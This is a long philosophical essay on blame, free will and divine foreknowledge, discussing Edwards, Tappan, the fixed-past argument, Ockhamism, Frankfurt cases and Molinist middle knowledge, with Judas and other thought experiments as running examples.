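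Even if the chained man hated helping and had never noticed his chain, he would not be to blame for leaving the old man in the yard. But he could be to blame for his ill will, much as Augustine's would-be adulterer was guilty even though he had no opportunity to commit adultery.

Habits make the test harder to use, as Edwards partly saw. He argues that nobody can will against his own present act of will, because that would mean willing and not willing the same thing at once. But a person can oppose his future choices. A drunkard may resolve at breakfast to stay sober and be drunk by nightfall, and Edwards allows that such a man can be in "miserable slavery" to his habit. He could have refused each glass if he had willed to. It is much less clear that he could have stayed sober all evening by willing it at breakfast, because he did will it then and still got drunk. So the test can give different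 answers about a single glass and a whole evening. Anyone who blames the man for the evening needs to say which of his acts of will was at fault.

### "I did not choose to be like this"

The man beside the open door may admit that he lacks only the will, but still object that he never chose to hate helping people. He may have had this character since childhood, and it seems unfair to blame him for what follows from it.

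Edwards answers in *The Essence of the Virtue and Vice of Dispositions of the Heart*, where he argues that a disposition is virtuous or vicious because of its nature and not because of its cause. Ingratitude, for example, deserves dislike because of what it is. People do not need to discover some earlier piece of ingratitude behind it before they disapprove. He supports this with a regress argument:

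1. Suppose that a bad disposition is a person's fault only if it came from something else that was his fault.
2. Then that earlier thing was his fault only if it, too, came from an earlier fault.
3. The same holds at every further step back.
4. If the series never ends, the fault never turns up anywhere. If it ends in a first bad choice, that choice did not come from an earlier fault, so either it was not his fault or it was his fault because of its own nature.

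Edwards sees no reason why the man's present hatred cannot be bad by nature if the first choice can be. This argument works well against the view that people must choose their characters before they can be responsible for them, because people would already need a character they had not chosen in order to make that choice.

Edwards also tries to explain why so many people look to causes. The movement of an arm is neither good nor bad in itself, so people rightly judge a blow by the intention that produced it. He thinks they then mistakenly judge the intention in the same way, by what produced it. He says the "author" of something can be the person who brought it about by an earlier choice, or simply the person who does it. People are to blame for an outward act only if they are its author in the first sense, but for an act of will the second sense is enough.

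A will can therefore be bad even if somebody else produced it. Edwards allows that producing a wicked will may also be wicked, but he counts that as a separate wickedness. The charge that God is the author of sin concerns the act of producing such a will.

Edwards is arguing here partly against the English theologian John Taylor, who held that "a necessary holiness is no holiness" and that Adam could not be righteous until he had chosen to be. Edwards replies that Adam's first choice of righteousness would then not be righteous, because no righteous choice came before it. In a note to another printing of *The Essence of the virtue and vice of dispositions of the heart*, an editor extends the argument to God and asks how an uncaused being could be virtuous if virtue depended on its cause.

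Edwards goes further than Augustine, who would not blame a creature for lacking help it had never had. If Edwards is right that only the nature of a disposition matters for blame, a creature could be blameworthy for a hatred it had from its first moment, though Edwards did not believe that God made Adam that way.

But the regress argument does not fully establish that conclusion. It defeats the demand that a bad will must come from an earlier bad will. A critic can make a weaker demand, such as that nobody else installed the bad will, or that the person had some real chance to become different. Neither demand creates an infinite regress. The critic can also accept that cruelty is bad by nature but deny that every cruel creature deserves blame for it. A dog may have a vicious temper without deserving blame in the way its owner might. Edwards tends not to distinguish the badness of a disposition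 from the guilt of the one who has it.

### Tappan and Whedon

In 1839 the American philosopher Henry Tappan published a full-length reply to Edwards, *A Review of Edwards's "Inquiry into the Freedom of the Will"*. He first states Edwards's case about as well as Edwards did. He admits that no court would accept the plea "I did the evil because I had the will to do it", because the judge would answer that the man's guilt lay in having that will.

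Tappan then attacks the phrase "he can if he will". "But he cannot if he don't will", he writes, and the neighbour does not will to help the old man in the yard. To help him, the neighbour needs a new act of will, which Edwards says requires a sufficient motive. The neighbour has no such motive and cannot give himself one, since he would need a motive to do that too. His choice goes back through a chain of causes to God, and no link could have been different. Tappan thinks a person deserves blame only if he had the power to do right, so he concludes that on Edwards's system nobody deserves blame for anything.

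Edwards would reply that the kind of cause matters, and that a choice caused by malice is different from a fall caused by gravity. Tappan thinks the difference is irrelevant. If motives necessitate choices, he says, they move a man's will as flowing water moves a water wheel. The man, unlike the wheel, notices what is happening, but both go where something else pushes them. He adds that if Edwards were right, people would be as responsible for their sensations as for their choices, because both would have causes they do not control.

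The comparison with sensations is less persuasive than the rest. People blame the neighbour for the attitude to the old man that his refusal expresses, and a pain in the knee expresses no attitude to anyone. Tappan's argument about ability is stronger. Even if the neighbour would help if he willed to, it does not follow that he can will to. Edwards replies, correctly, that "he cannot will, if he does will" is a contradiction, but this leaves open whether a man who does not will is able to.

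Suppose instead that the man by the door longs to help, but there is a dog in the yard and he is so terrified of dogs that he cannot bring himself to step outside. He would go if he willed to, so by Edwards's test his inability is moral, like that of the man who hates helping. Yet most people would excuse him, or at least blame him far less. Edwards can account for this only by considering what kind of inclination stops him, since terror of dogs is not malice. That seems right, but it means that failing to act because one lacks the will is not always enough for blame.

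Daniel Whedon, a nineteenth-century American Methodist, wanted to show where the regress goes wrong. Newhall, in *Whedon on the Will*, quotes Whedon's aim of reconciling the sense of responsibility with what the intellect concludes about choice. According to the blog Learn Theology, his answer is that the will itself causes the choice and can produce either option, so no earlier choice is needed. When the woman who found a wallet decides to return it, her will causes that choice, and her honesty explains its purpose. If she had kept the wallet, her will would still have caused the choice, and her need for money would have explained its purpose.

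This stops the regress if such causes are possible. Edwards had already considered the suggestion that the first exercise of the will does not come from an earlier choice. He answered that the mind would then have played no part in it and could not have prevented it. Wingard raises a similar worry about luck. If everything about the woman beforehand is compatible with either choice, nothing about her fully explains why she returned the wallet instead of keeping it. Whedon can explain how she could be the source of her choice, but not why she made that choice.

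Tappan and Whedon may be right that people lack the power to will otherwise on Edwards's account, but that doesn't settle whether blame requires that power. The dutiful child deserves credit for a love that makes killing his father unthinkable, which is a problem for anyone who says blame requires such power. A critic could agree that the child deserves credit and still hold that blame requires the power to will otherwise, because it is worse to blame someone unfairly than to praise him too generously.

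### Was Edwards a typical Calvinist?

Scholars disagree about how closely Edwards's book matches the older Reformed tradition, though his critics often treated it as the standard Calvinist account. Calvin's argument in the *Institutes* concerns fallen people's inability to will the good, and he does not support it with a theory about the strongest motive. Although he calls sin voluntary, he objects to treating "voluntary" as if it meant "free". Edwards's theory covers every choice anyone makes, and he readily calls people free when they can do as they please.

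Some earlier critics complained that Edwards had brought in the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes. Tappan's title page quotes the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who feared that Edwards's book had won "a favourable hearing" for doctrines long associated with Hobbes and his followers. More recently, the historian Richard Muller has argued that many earlier Reformed theologians thought the will kept a real power to choose otherwise, even under God's decree, and that Edwards broke with them. The philosopher Paul Helm has argued that Edwards stayed closer to their view.

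Reformed writers also disagreed about the meaning of "able". A passage on the website Calvin and Calvinism contrasts Edwards with "the elder Calvinists", who would not separate the will from its moral condition. Edwards could say that a sinner has a natural ability to obey God because he has a working mind and body and lacks only the inclination. The older writers thought that a will set against God was unable to obey. Some later Calvinists relied heavily on Edwards's distinction, but others, including Atwater, were more cautious. His 1854 article *Modern Explanations of the Doctrine of Inability* praises a standard treatise on the subject but questions parts of its account.

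The disagreement matters because Calvin's distinction does not depend on Edwards's theory. Someone can hold that a sinner acts voluntarily though he cannot do good, without deciding whether motives determine his everyday choices.

### Inside the person but outside the will

Edwards's test separates people who lacked the power to act from people who lacked the will. The neighbour may have inherited his hatred of helping, fallen into it by habit, or been designed to have it, but in each case he would still have got up if he had willed to. Edwards thinks the hatred's origin makes no difference to the neighbour's guilt. Those who side with Augustine or Tappan will want to know where the hatred came from before they blame him.

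Edwards counts an inability as moral only when it lies in the will, so an obstacle elsewhere in the person is natural. People often misapply the test by treating every internal obstacle as moral. Suppose a stroke has left a nurse unable to read a drug label, and she gives a patient the wrong drug without knowing that anything is wrong. The defect is in her own brain and nobody forced her, but her inability is natural because she would have given the right drug if willing it were enough. A colleague who can read the label but doesn't bother to look has no such excuse, even if years of indifference have made it certain that she won't.

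## Whether foreknowledge removes blame

Suppose Judas had a sound mind, all the help he needed and no obstacle outside his own will. He could still complain that God had always known he would take the silver, and that nobody can do what God knows they will not do. This complaint is about his maker's knowledge, not about anything in Judas himself.

### Two meanings of "must"

Evodius tells Augustine that whatever God foreknows must happen, and asks how the will can then be free. Plantinga (1986) lays out the reasoning in *On Ockham's Way Out*. If God knows that a person will do something, that person must do it, and so has no power to refrain and is not free.

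The first step can mean either of two things:

- Necessarily, if God knows that Judas will betray Jesus, Judas will betray him.
- If God knows that Judas will betray Jesus, Judas will betray him necessarily.

The first sentence is true, because nobody can know something false. But Evodius's argument needs the second, which the first does not support. Thomas Aquinas used Socrates as an example. If someone sees Socrates sitting, Socrates must be sitting, but he could have stayed on his feet. Similarly, a widow's husband must have died before her, but he could have outlived her.

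### The argument from the fixed past

Jonathan Edwards had a better argument, which the philosopher Nelson Pike revived in a new form in 1965. It starts from the ordinary thought that nobody can do anything about the past. David Hunt and Linda Zagzebski give a careful version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), which they revised in February 2026. Applied to Judas, it runs:

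1. The day before Judas went to the chief priests, God believed that he would offer to betray Jesus, and God cannot be wrong.
2. The past is fixed, in the sense that nobody can now do anything about it.
3. So when Judas set out, God's belief was fixed.
4. Necessarily, if God believed that Judas would make the offer, Judas would make it.
5. If one thing is fixed, and it necessarily brings another with it, the other is fixed too.
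6. So Judas's offer was fixed before he made it.
7. So Judas could not do otherwise.
8. Nobody who cannot do otherwise acts freely.
9. So Judas did not make the offer freely.

Anyone who thinks that blame requires this kind of freedom must then let Judas off.

The new argument does not repeat Evodius's mistake. Let B stand for God's belief and A for Judas's offer, and read □ as "necessarily" and F as "it is now fixed that". Evodius infers □A from □(B → A) and B, but □A does not follow. In the new argument, FA is inferred from □(B → A) and FB. The second premise is that God's belief is fixed as well as real, and the offer's fixedness comes from that. Philosophers generally agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise.

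The argument also needs a believer who cannot be wrong. A woman who has eaten out with her husband for thirty years may know that he will order the fish. Her belief is also in the past by the time he orders, but he could still order the lamb, and she would then have been wrong. Zagzebski (2025) points out in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism* that the argument depends on no other feature of God. The same puzzle would arise for any infallible believer, so a reply that relies on another feature of God leaves the general puzzle unsolved.

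Edwards readily accepted that Judas could not have done otherwise, and he used the argument from foreknowledge against libertarian freedom. He thought people were to blame for what they did willingly, even if they did it by necessity. The argument is a problem mainly for those who think Judas deserves blame only if he could have done otherwise.

### Did God believe it beforehand?

Open theists deny that God had any such belief. Some think there is no truth yet about what a free person will do. Others, such as William Hasker and Richard Swinburne, have held that there are such truths but that nobody could know them infallibly in advance. On both views, God knows everything that anyone can know, including how likely each choice is. Open theists add that the God of the Bible takes risks and is sometimes disappointed, though critics think taking such risks would be reckless.

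The main difficulty for open theists is prophecy. They can explain how Jesus knew at supper that one of the Twelve would betray him, because Judas had already taken the money and Jesus needed to know only the present. But in John's Gospel Jesus knew from the beginning who would betray him, and he told Peter that Peter would deny him three times before morning. An open theist has to treat these as very good forecasts that could have failed, or explain them some other way. Many believers will find that unacceptable, since it gives up part of what they meant by calling God all-knowing.

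Boethius, a philosopher of the early sixth century, also denied that God believed anything the day before, but his reason was that God is outside time. Aquinas compared God to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the circumference. On this view, God sees the betrayal as it happens, much as a bystander would, and seeing it does not make the man commit it.

The Boethian view that God knows things timelessly may only move the problem. Judas can do no more about what God timelessly knows than about what God knew yesterday, so eternity might be as fixed as the past. Boethians can fairly answer that people have firm intuitions about the past and hardly any about eternity. They have more trouble with an example from Peter van Inwagen, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even a timeless God could produce a stone slab that exists within time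 and is inscribed with what someone will do years later. Jesus's prediction that the apostle Peter would deny him seems to work the same way, since an infallible statement about the denial was already part of the past when Peter reached the courtyard.

### Is all of the past fixed?

William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher, accepted that God believed beforehand what people would do, but denied that the whole of the past is fixed. Suppose a woman published the first of her three novels in 1990. That is a fact about 1990, but it depends on what she did later, and in 1991 she could still have given up writing. Philosophers call such facts "soft" and facts strictly about the past "hard". Ockham's followers think God's past beliefs about the future are soft facts.

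Pike had argued that if Judas could have refused to betray Jesus, he could have made God's belief that he would do it false, brought it about that God never held that belief, or brought it about that God did not exist. Plantinga agrees that the first and third are absurd, but he defends the second, properly understood. Judas could not change the past by erasing a belief God had already held. But he could have refused, and if he had, God would have believed all along that he was going to refuse.

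But a belief is a state of mind, so God's having held this one seems as firmly past as an explosion last week, unlike a novel's being the first of three. The philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that the same state of God's mind would have to count as one belief if Judas made the offer and as a different belief, or none, if he did not. Michael Nelson has recently suggested that only part of the belief is soft. On his account, the thought that Judas will betray Jesus is in God's mind whatever happens, but God's assent to it depends on what Judas does. This makes the proposal clearer, but God's assent is the part that seemed firmly past.

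Other philosophers, including Trenton Merricks, argue that God's foreknowledge depends on what people will do. Origen, a third-century Christian theologian, had already said that God knows things because they are going to happen, rather than the reverse. On this view, Judas is limited only by the parts of the past that do not depend on what he is about to do, so God's foreknowledge does not limit him.

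Patrick Todd tests this with a case in which God punished you yesterday for something you will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as foreknowledge would, but it is hard to believe that you could still refrain after being punished for it. Defenders reply that part of the past also depends on future acts in time-travel stories, where it seems less obvious that the past is fixed. Neither side's examples are likely to persuade someone with firm opposing intuitions.

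### Does the fixedness pass to the act?

The argument also assumes that if God's belief is fixed, whatever the belief guarantees is fixed too. Luis de Molina may have denied this. On Alfred Freddoso's reading, Molina accepted that God's past belief was fixed but not that the act it guaranteed was. The obvious objection to denying the assumption is that it looks almost like a rule of logic. If God already holds the belief, and could not hold it without the betrayal happening, it is hard to see how Judas could still avoid the betrayal.

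Molina's middle knowledge is God's supposed knowledge of what every possible creature would freely do. In *More on Molinism*, Fischer (2009) argues that it doesn't answer the argument that foreknowledge rules out doing otherwise, though people often expect it to help. Middle knowledge might explain how God governs a world of free creatures, but it assumes that a creature can do otherwise even though God knows what it will do, which is what the argument is meant to disprove.

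In 2025 Fabio Lampert constructed a parallel argument, based on God's knowledge of certain other truths, that leads to an absurd conclusion. He suspects that the assumption about necessity, which both arguments share, is to blame. Zagzebski also questions it. She thinks that when people call the past fixed, they mean that nothing can now cause it or prevent it. Nothing can now cause God to have believed yesterday that Judas would make his offer. If whatever the belief guarantees were also uncausable, nothing could now cause Judas to make the offer, which is plainly false, since Judas can. Because being uncausable does not carry over from the belief to the offer, she asks why anyone should be confident that being unpreventable does. A fatalist, who thinks that everything happens by necessity, can reply that the cases differ because everyone agrees that future events have causes. But then the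 principle about prevention is no more certain than the fatalism it is supposed to prove.

Zagzebski also thinks that the necessity of the past is incoherent as philosophers usually describe it. They say that the past is necessary simply because it is past, while the future is open. But if any truth about the past guarantees a truth about the future, that future truth is necessary too, and the contrast disappears. Foreknowledge is one example. Another is a God who did not have to exist but could never stop existing once he did. A fatalist may reply that he needs only the fixed past and never believed in the open future. That is reasonable, but he then has to explain why being past should make something necessary if the future is just as necessary.

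### Blame without alternatives

*On Augustine's way out* (Hunt, 1999) tries to rehabilitate Augustine's reply to Evodius, which has had few admirers. Hunt reads Augustine as accepting that a foreknown sinner cannot do otherwise, but denying that this makes him unfree. The idea depends on a distinction Visala draws between two kinds of control, having alternatives and being the source of the act, so that it comes from one's own will and reason. God's foreknowledge might take away Judas's alternatives and still leave him the source of what he did.

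A well-known thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt makes this easier to accept. Black wants Smith dead and secretly puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to decide against killing Smith, the device will make her decide to kill him. Jones decides to kill Smith on her own, and the device does nothing. She could not have decided otherwise, but most people think she is to blame, since the device played no part in what she did.

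Libertarians have a strong reply. The device needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees her decision, they will say she was not free, and if it does not, she could still have decided otherwise. Hunt thinks foreknowledge escapes this difficulty because God needs no sign and never intervenes. Foreknowledge would remove the alternatives without causing anything. Either the argument from the fixed past fails to show that Judas could not do otherwise, or it shows that he could not, but for a reason that had nothing to do with why he acted.

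The chained neighbour who hated helping and had never noticed his chain is a problem for this view. The chain wasn't why he stayed put, but it still excused him for leaving the old man in the yard. So a lack of alternatives can excuse a person even when it doesn't explain his behaviour. Augustine's defenders could say that this is true only of failures to act, and that Judas acted. They would then need to explain why the difference matters so much.

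### Knowing, predicting and causing

Part of the complaint's appeal comes from confusing knowing, predicting and causing. An astronomer knows when the next eclipse will be, but her knowledge doesn't cause it. A prediction is different because it is spoken, and speaking can have effects. A father who tells his son that he will fail his exams may discourage him so much that he does fail. If so, the father's words helped cause the failure, though his private opinion would not have. Judas had made his bargain before Jesus announced the betrayal at supper, so the announcement cannot have prompted the bargain, although it did come before the kiss.

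If God merely foresaw the betrayal, his knowledge contributed nothing to it. Whether Judas was to blame, and how much, would depend on the earlier questions about his nature, the help he had and the kind of inability he had, if any, just as it would if nobody had known. God would not be to blame just for knowing, either. He might be to blame for something he did or failed to do with the knowledge, but that would need a separate argument.

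Theological determinists doubt that God could foresee an event without causing it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their argument, a future event must already be settled if anyone is to know about it. Before creation only God existed, so only God could have settled it. The argument treats God's knowledge as evidence that he caused the event, not as the cause itself. Similarly, if a man knows on Monday which horse will win on Saturday, people will suspect that he has fixed the race. But that suspicion depends on his having no other way to find out. If God can simply see the future, whether from outside time or by looking ahead, he need not have arranged what he sees, though nobody has a good account of how he could see it.

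Todd also thinks that if foreknowledge makes people unfree, it is because something must have caused their acts for God to know about them, and that cause is what makes them unfree. In articles published in 2025, Fischer and Ryan Wasserman answer that a limit on freedom need not be causal. If a person is free to do only what is consistent with the past as it actually was, God's past belief about what he will do could limit his freedom without causing his act.

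### Knowledge that comes too late

It seems natural to imagine God looking ahead, seeing that Judas would betray Jesus, and making him anyway. Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, argues that simple foreknowledge could not work like this. Simple foreknowledge is complete knowledge of the actual future, without determinism and without middle knowledge. It already includes everything God himself will do. Hasker's argument has three steps:

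1. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the decision must come after the foreknowledge in the order of explanation.
2. If God's foreknowledge includes a decision, the decision must come before the foreknowledge in that order.
3. So if his foreknowledge includes all his decisions, he cannot base any of them on it.

Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, answers with a parody, which argues that John cannot be both a father and a son because a father must have been born before someone and a son must have been born after someone. The mistake is to treat both uses of "someone" as referring to the same person. Hunt thinks Hasker makes the same mistake with "foreknowledge". He imagines God playing rock-paper-scissors with Satan. God silently chooses first, Satan freely chooses, and then God reveals his choice. God chooses rock because he foresees that Satan will choose scissors. His knowledge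 of his own choice comes later in the order of explanation than his knowledge of Satan's, although he has had both all along.

*Et Tu, Zimmerman?* (Hasker, 2024) compares Hunt's God to a child who peeks between her fingers during hide and seek. God looks only at the part of the future he needs, but the rest is still there, including the move he is supposed to be deciding on. Hunt can reply that God's move is there only because God decides on it, which seems right for the game.

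Real events are harder to separate than moves in a game. Hasker discusses the evacuation of Allied troops from Dunkirk in 1940, when calm weather and fog helped the boats. Suppose God foresaw that the Germans would surround the troops and arranged the weather earlier to help the evacuation. The weather would also have affected how the troops moved, and so the encirclement that God foresaw. His decision would then depend on an event that depended on his decision. Dean Zimmerman, who defends the usefulness of foreknowledge against Hasker, agrees that God cannot reason in a circle like this, and looks for cases where the foreseen event does not depend on the decision.

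Hunt may be right that simple foreknowledge is sometimes useful, but it could not have helped God decide whether to create Judas. There would be no betrayal to foresee unless God decided to create him, so God could not first foresee the betrayal and then use it to make that decision. For that, God would have needed to know what Judas would do if he were created, which is what middle knowledge is supposed to supply.

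### Foreseeing an act and making the agent

The puzzle about blame included the claim that God knew what each person would do before making them. "Before" can mean earlier in time or earlier in the order of explanation. A God with only simple foreknowledge knew about the betrayal long before Judas was born, but that knowledge depended on his decision to create Judas, so he could not use it to make the decision. He therefore differs from a manufacturer who reads a damning test report and ships the product anyway. Blaming a maker for knowingly making a bad agent requires showing that the maker could have used the knowledge when deciding whether to make it.

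People often wrongly infer "I could not help it" from "my maker knew I would do it". The argument from the fixed past does not apply to a maker who can be wrong, because his belief does not guarantee what the agent will do, however good his forecasts are. He may forecast well because he built the agent to behave that way, just as a cheat who has loaded a die can confidently bet on a six. The agent may then have a real complaint about how he built it, but that complaint would be just as strong if he had never made a forecast.

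## Choosing which free creatures to make: Molina's middle knowledge

Luis de Molina developed his theory of middle knowledge to explain how God could use knowledge of Judas's choices in deciding whether to create him, which simple foreknowledge does not allow.

According to Andersen's *Middle Knowledge* (2023), the idea came out of Jesuit teaching in the Portuguese cities of Coimbra and Évora in the 1560s. Another Jesuit, Pedro da Fonseca, also claimed it, but Molina published it first. The Jesuits' favourite evidence for it was a Bible story, which the philosopher Robert Adams retells in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977). David is in the town of Keilah when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand David over, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, so neither event happens.

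God's answers would have been false as plain predictions. The Jesuits took them as truths about what Saul and the townspeople would freely have done if David had stayed. Philosophers now use the term "counterfactual of freedom" for a statement of what a particular free creature would do in particular circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

### Could, would and will

Molina divided God's knowledge into three stages, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes. Applied to Judas, they are:

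1. Natural knowledge covers everything that must be so or could be so. God knows that one and one make two, that Judas could take the silver, and that he could refuse it.
2. Middle knowledge covers what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation. God knows that Judas would take the silver if he went to the chief priests in a certain state of mind.
3. Free knowledge covers what actually happens. God knows that Judas does take the silver, because God has decided to create him and to let those circumstances arise.

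God's decision about what to create comes between the second stage and the third. The stages are an order of explanation, not of time.

The facts at the second stage are contingent, meaning they could have been different, but God does not control them. Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, explains why a Molinist needs both features. If it were a necessary truth that Judas would take the silver in those circumstances, he could not refuse it. If God had made it true, God would have made the betrayal follow from the circumstances, and Judas would again lack libertarian freedom. God also needs these facts to make his decision, so they cannot result from it. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, defends the theory and compares the facts to a hand of cards dealt to God "by no one in particular".

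### Two possible people

Suppose that God could make only two people, Ruth and Tom. Each would face one moral choice in life, on finding a wallet in the street. It would happen either in a month when the rent is paid or in a month when it is overdue. This is what they would freely do:

| Possible person | Finds the wallet with the rent paid | Finds the wallet with the rent overdue |
|---|---|---|
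| Ruth | Returns it | Keeps it |
| Tom | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Nothing forces any of these responses. Tom could return the wallet in either month, but he wouldn't.

Ruth has five possibilities. She might never exist, or she might find the wallet in either month and then either return it or keep it. Tom has the same five, so if neither affects the other there are 25 possible worlds. God can bring about only nine of them, because for each person he can choose only between no life, a life with the rent paid and a life with the rent overdue. The table shows what each person, if created, would then do with the wallet. Philosophers call these nine worlds feasible.

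The other 16 worlds are possible, but God cannot bring them about. In some of them Ruth and Tom both exist and both return their wallets, which is possible because Tom is able to be honest. But if God creates Tom and leaves him free, Tom will keep the wallet, and if God makes him return it, Tom does not return it freely. So any world God can create with a free Tom in it includes a theft. To have a free person and no theft, God has to create Ruth alone and make sure her rent is paid.

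Choosing a world therefore means choosing who exists and what situations they face, knowing how each will respond. Molinists say that God "strongly actualizes" what he causes directly and "weakly actualizes" what a creature freely does in a situation where he has placed it. God strongly actualizes Ruth's rent being paid and weakly actualizes her honesty, though Molina also thought that God cooperates in everything a creature does.

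### Would everyone go wrong at least once?

If one entry in the table were changed so that Ruth would keep the wallet even with her rent paid, anyone God could create would steal, and he could not have free people without theft. Alvin Plantinga, who reinvented middle knowledge in the 1970s, used this idea to answer the charge that a good God and evil could not both exist. He said a creature has "transworld depravity" if, were God to make it and leave it free, it would do at least one wrong thing no matter what else God did. Such a creature need not be wicked. In each life God could give it, it might face thousands of choices and get only one wrong.

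Plantinga claimed only that every creature God could make might be like this, which was enough to answer a charge of contradiction. In *A counterexample to Plantinga’s Free Will Defense*, Alexander Pruss argues that this isn't even possible. He thinks that, on standard Molinist assumptions, there are two morally perfect worlds, and God must be able to bring about at least one of them.

Whether universal depravity is at all likely is a separate question. Adams thinks that Molina and Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit who developed the theory, would both have denied it. Suárez found it incredible that God could not obtain a particular good act from a creature while leaving that creature free. God has endless ways of helping people from within, for example by clearing their thoughts or stirring their feelings, and some of these would plausibly work. Molina believed that God kept Jesus and Mary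 from all sin by giving them help that he knew they would freely accept. If God could do that for Mary, it is hard to see why he could not do it for others.

If Judas would have done something terrible in any life God could give him, God could have prevented it only by not making him or by taking away his freedom. But if Suárez is right, there was probably some help that Judas would freely have accepted, and God knew what it was and did not give it. This again raises the question of why Peter got the help he needed and Judas did not. Molinists can at least say that Judas was able to stay loyal without that help, which Augustine could not say of fallen people without grace.

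### Why Judas is still to blame

Molinists blame Judas because nothing determined that he would make his offer to the chief priests. God put him in that situation knowing what he would do, but did not cause the choice or make it true that Judas would choose that way. Molina's view differs here from that of Edwards, who held that a sinner's strongest motive guarantees what he does. For Molina, Judas could have decided not to make the offer even if all his motives had been the same.

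Thomas Flint, a leading Molinist whose argument Bergmann endorses, adds that people have a power over these facts that God lacks. Judas was able to refuse, and if he had refused, it would have been false that he would betray Jesus in those circumstances. God could have kept Judas out of those circumstances, but could not have put him in them, left him free and made it false that he would betray Jesus. This is a good reply to the charge that Judas was a puppet, but it is odd to give Judas power over a fact that God had already taken into account when deciding whether to create him.

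### What makes the facts true?

Adams doubts that there are any such facts. He asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. The siege itself cannot, because it never happened. Logic and the laws of nature cannot either, because if they had guaranteed the siege, Saul would not have been free. Saul did intend to attack, but his character and intentions support only the claim that he would probably have done so, because free people sometimes act out of character or change their minds. That probability gave David good reason to leave, but Molina's account requires God to know for certain what Saul would have done.

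Molina's answer was that God's mind so far surpasses any created will that he knows with certainty what a free creature would do, even though this is in itself uncertain. Suárez saw that this answer fails, because once God understands everything there is to understand about Saul, an even greater mind would have nothing more to find. He proposed instead that each possible creature has the property of being one who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation. Nothing else about the creature, and nothing outside it, explains why it has that property rather than the opposite one. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, but he admits that it is hard to refute people who claim a basic understanding he lacks.

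One of the examples Plantinga relies on is a mayor of Boston who takes a bribe of $35,000 to drop his opposition to a new road. It seems clear that the mayor would also have taken $36,000. Adams agrees, but he thinks this is true because the mayor really did take a bribe and another thousand dollars would not have put him off. God could not have relied on the actual bribe when deciding whether to create the mayor.

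Adams is more troubled by an example of his own. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of minced beef, the butcher would surely have sold it to him, and freely. Perhaps there was a tiny chance that the butcher would refuse, or perhaps his habits determined what he would do, in which case he was not free in the libertarian sense. Adams is not quite content with either answer, but neither gives Molina the certain truth about a free choice that he needs.

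Plantinga also explains these statements in terms of possible worlds. To say that Saul would have attacked if David had stayed is to say that he attacks in the world most like ours in which David stays. Adams replies that this only restates the problem, because the relevant likenesses are in people's characters and the laws of nature, which he has already ruled out. The account also makes the facts depend on which world is actual. That depends partly on what God decides to create, so the facts would again be settled too late to guide his decision.

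Some defenders of middle knowledge argue that it is no more problematic than foreknowledge, since a future act does not yet exist either. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects this defence because he thinks the two kinds of knowledge differ too much. One difference is that a true prediction eventually has an event to match it, whereas the siege of Keilah never happens. Bergmann follows the philosopher Trenton Merricks in accepting that facts about what creatures would freely do have no further ground. This position is consistent, but it commits Molinists to a vast number of unexplained facts, many of them about people who never exist.

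If Adams is right, God knows only how free creatures would probably behave, so he has to take risks. Adams thinks that with so many free choices in the world, God could not have expected all of them to be good. But he finds it very plausible that God could have acted in ways that would probably have given him better-behaved creatures. Giving up middle knowledge therefore does not fully excuse God, who would still have to explain why he did not act in those ways.

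### Choosing people by how they will respond

Even if there are such facts, using them to get what one wants from people sounds like manipulation. William Hasker made this complaint, and Dean Zimmerman has since sharpened it with two points, which Bergmann sets out and answers. The first is that the facts God finds might link people's choices to almost anything, so God might be able to get a man to choose one way or the other by rearranging specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang. The second is that the facts might give God this kind of control over every possible action of every possible person. Zimmerman finds it incredible that people in such a world could be free. He is tempted to say that being free includes not being under someone else's complete control, but he admits that he does not know how to prove it.

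Bergmann answers the first point by arguing that circumstances are relevant to a choice only if they can affect the person's mental states, which dust from before the Big Bang cannot. This restriction seems sensible, but it still leaves God many relevant circumstances to choose from, such as headaches and chance remarks.

On the second point, Bergmann argues that control over all possible people is no worse than the control over actual people that every Molinist accepts. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey, tells them what to say to the owner, and seems to know he will let them take it. Zimmerman agrees that if the owner is free, so are the people in Zimmerman's own extreme case, and Bergmann thinks the owner is free. Bergmann also dislikes the word "manipulation" because it suggests bad motives and a lack of respect. Good parents steer their children to some extent,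 and even the God of open theism could use his knowledge of people's characters to influence them for their own good.

Selection differs from much of what people call manipulation. Suppose a smuggler knows which one of ten customs officers would take a bribe, and she offers it to him and he accepts. She has not tampered with his mind, and he could have refused. Few people would excuse him because she picked him knowing he would accept, so the objection does not show that Judas is blameless. But the smuggler is hardly innocent either. Bergmann relies on God's good intentions towards the people he steers. Those intentions are harder to believe in for Judas, since Jesus says it would be better for him never to have been born, than for someone who goes without a donkey for an afternoon.

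### Was Eve's act explained before she acted?

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, offer an argument that depends less on how one feels about control. It concerns Eve, who sins when a serpent tempts her:

1. If Molinism is true, some set of facts fully explains Eve's sin, as well as everything she does that influences whether she sins.
2. If some set of facts fully explains a person's act, as well as everything she does that influences it, she does not act freely.
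3. So if Molinism is true, Eve does not sin freely.

The first premise comes from the order of Molina's stages. God takes into account that Eve would sin if a serpent tempted her, and then decides to create her and let it happen. This fact and God's decision together guarantee the sin. In the order of explanation, both come before anything Eve does, so she has no part in either. All her earlier choices were guaranteed in the same way, so she cannot point to any of them as her independent contribution.

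Two stories about a man called Plum support the second premise. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly, so he decides to kill White. He does not seem free, because the button press fully explains his decision and he did nothing to bring the press about. In the second, Plum wants White dead but fears losing his nerve, so he pays the scientists to press the button. He does seem responsible here, because nothing fully explains his decision to pay them. Climenhaga and Rubio think that Molinism puts Eve in the position of the first Plum.

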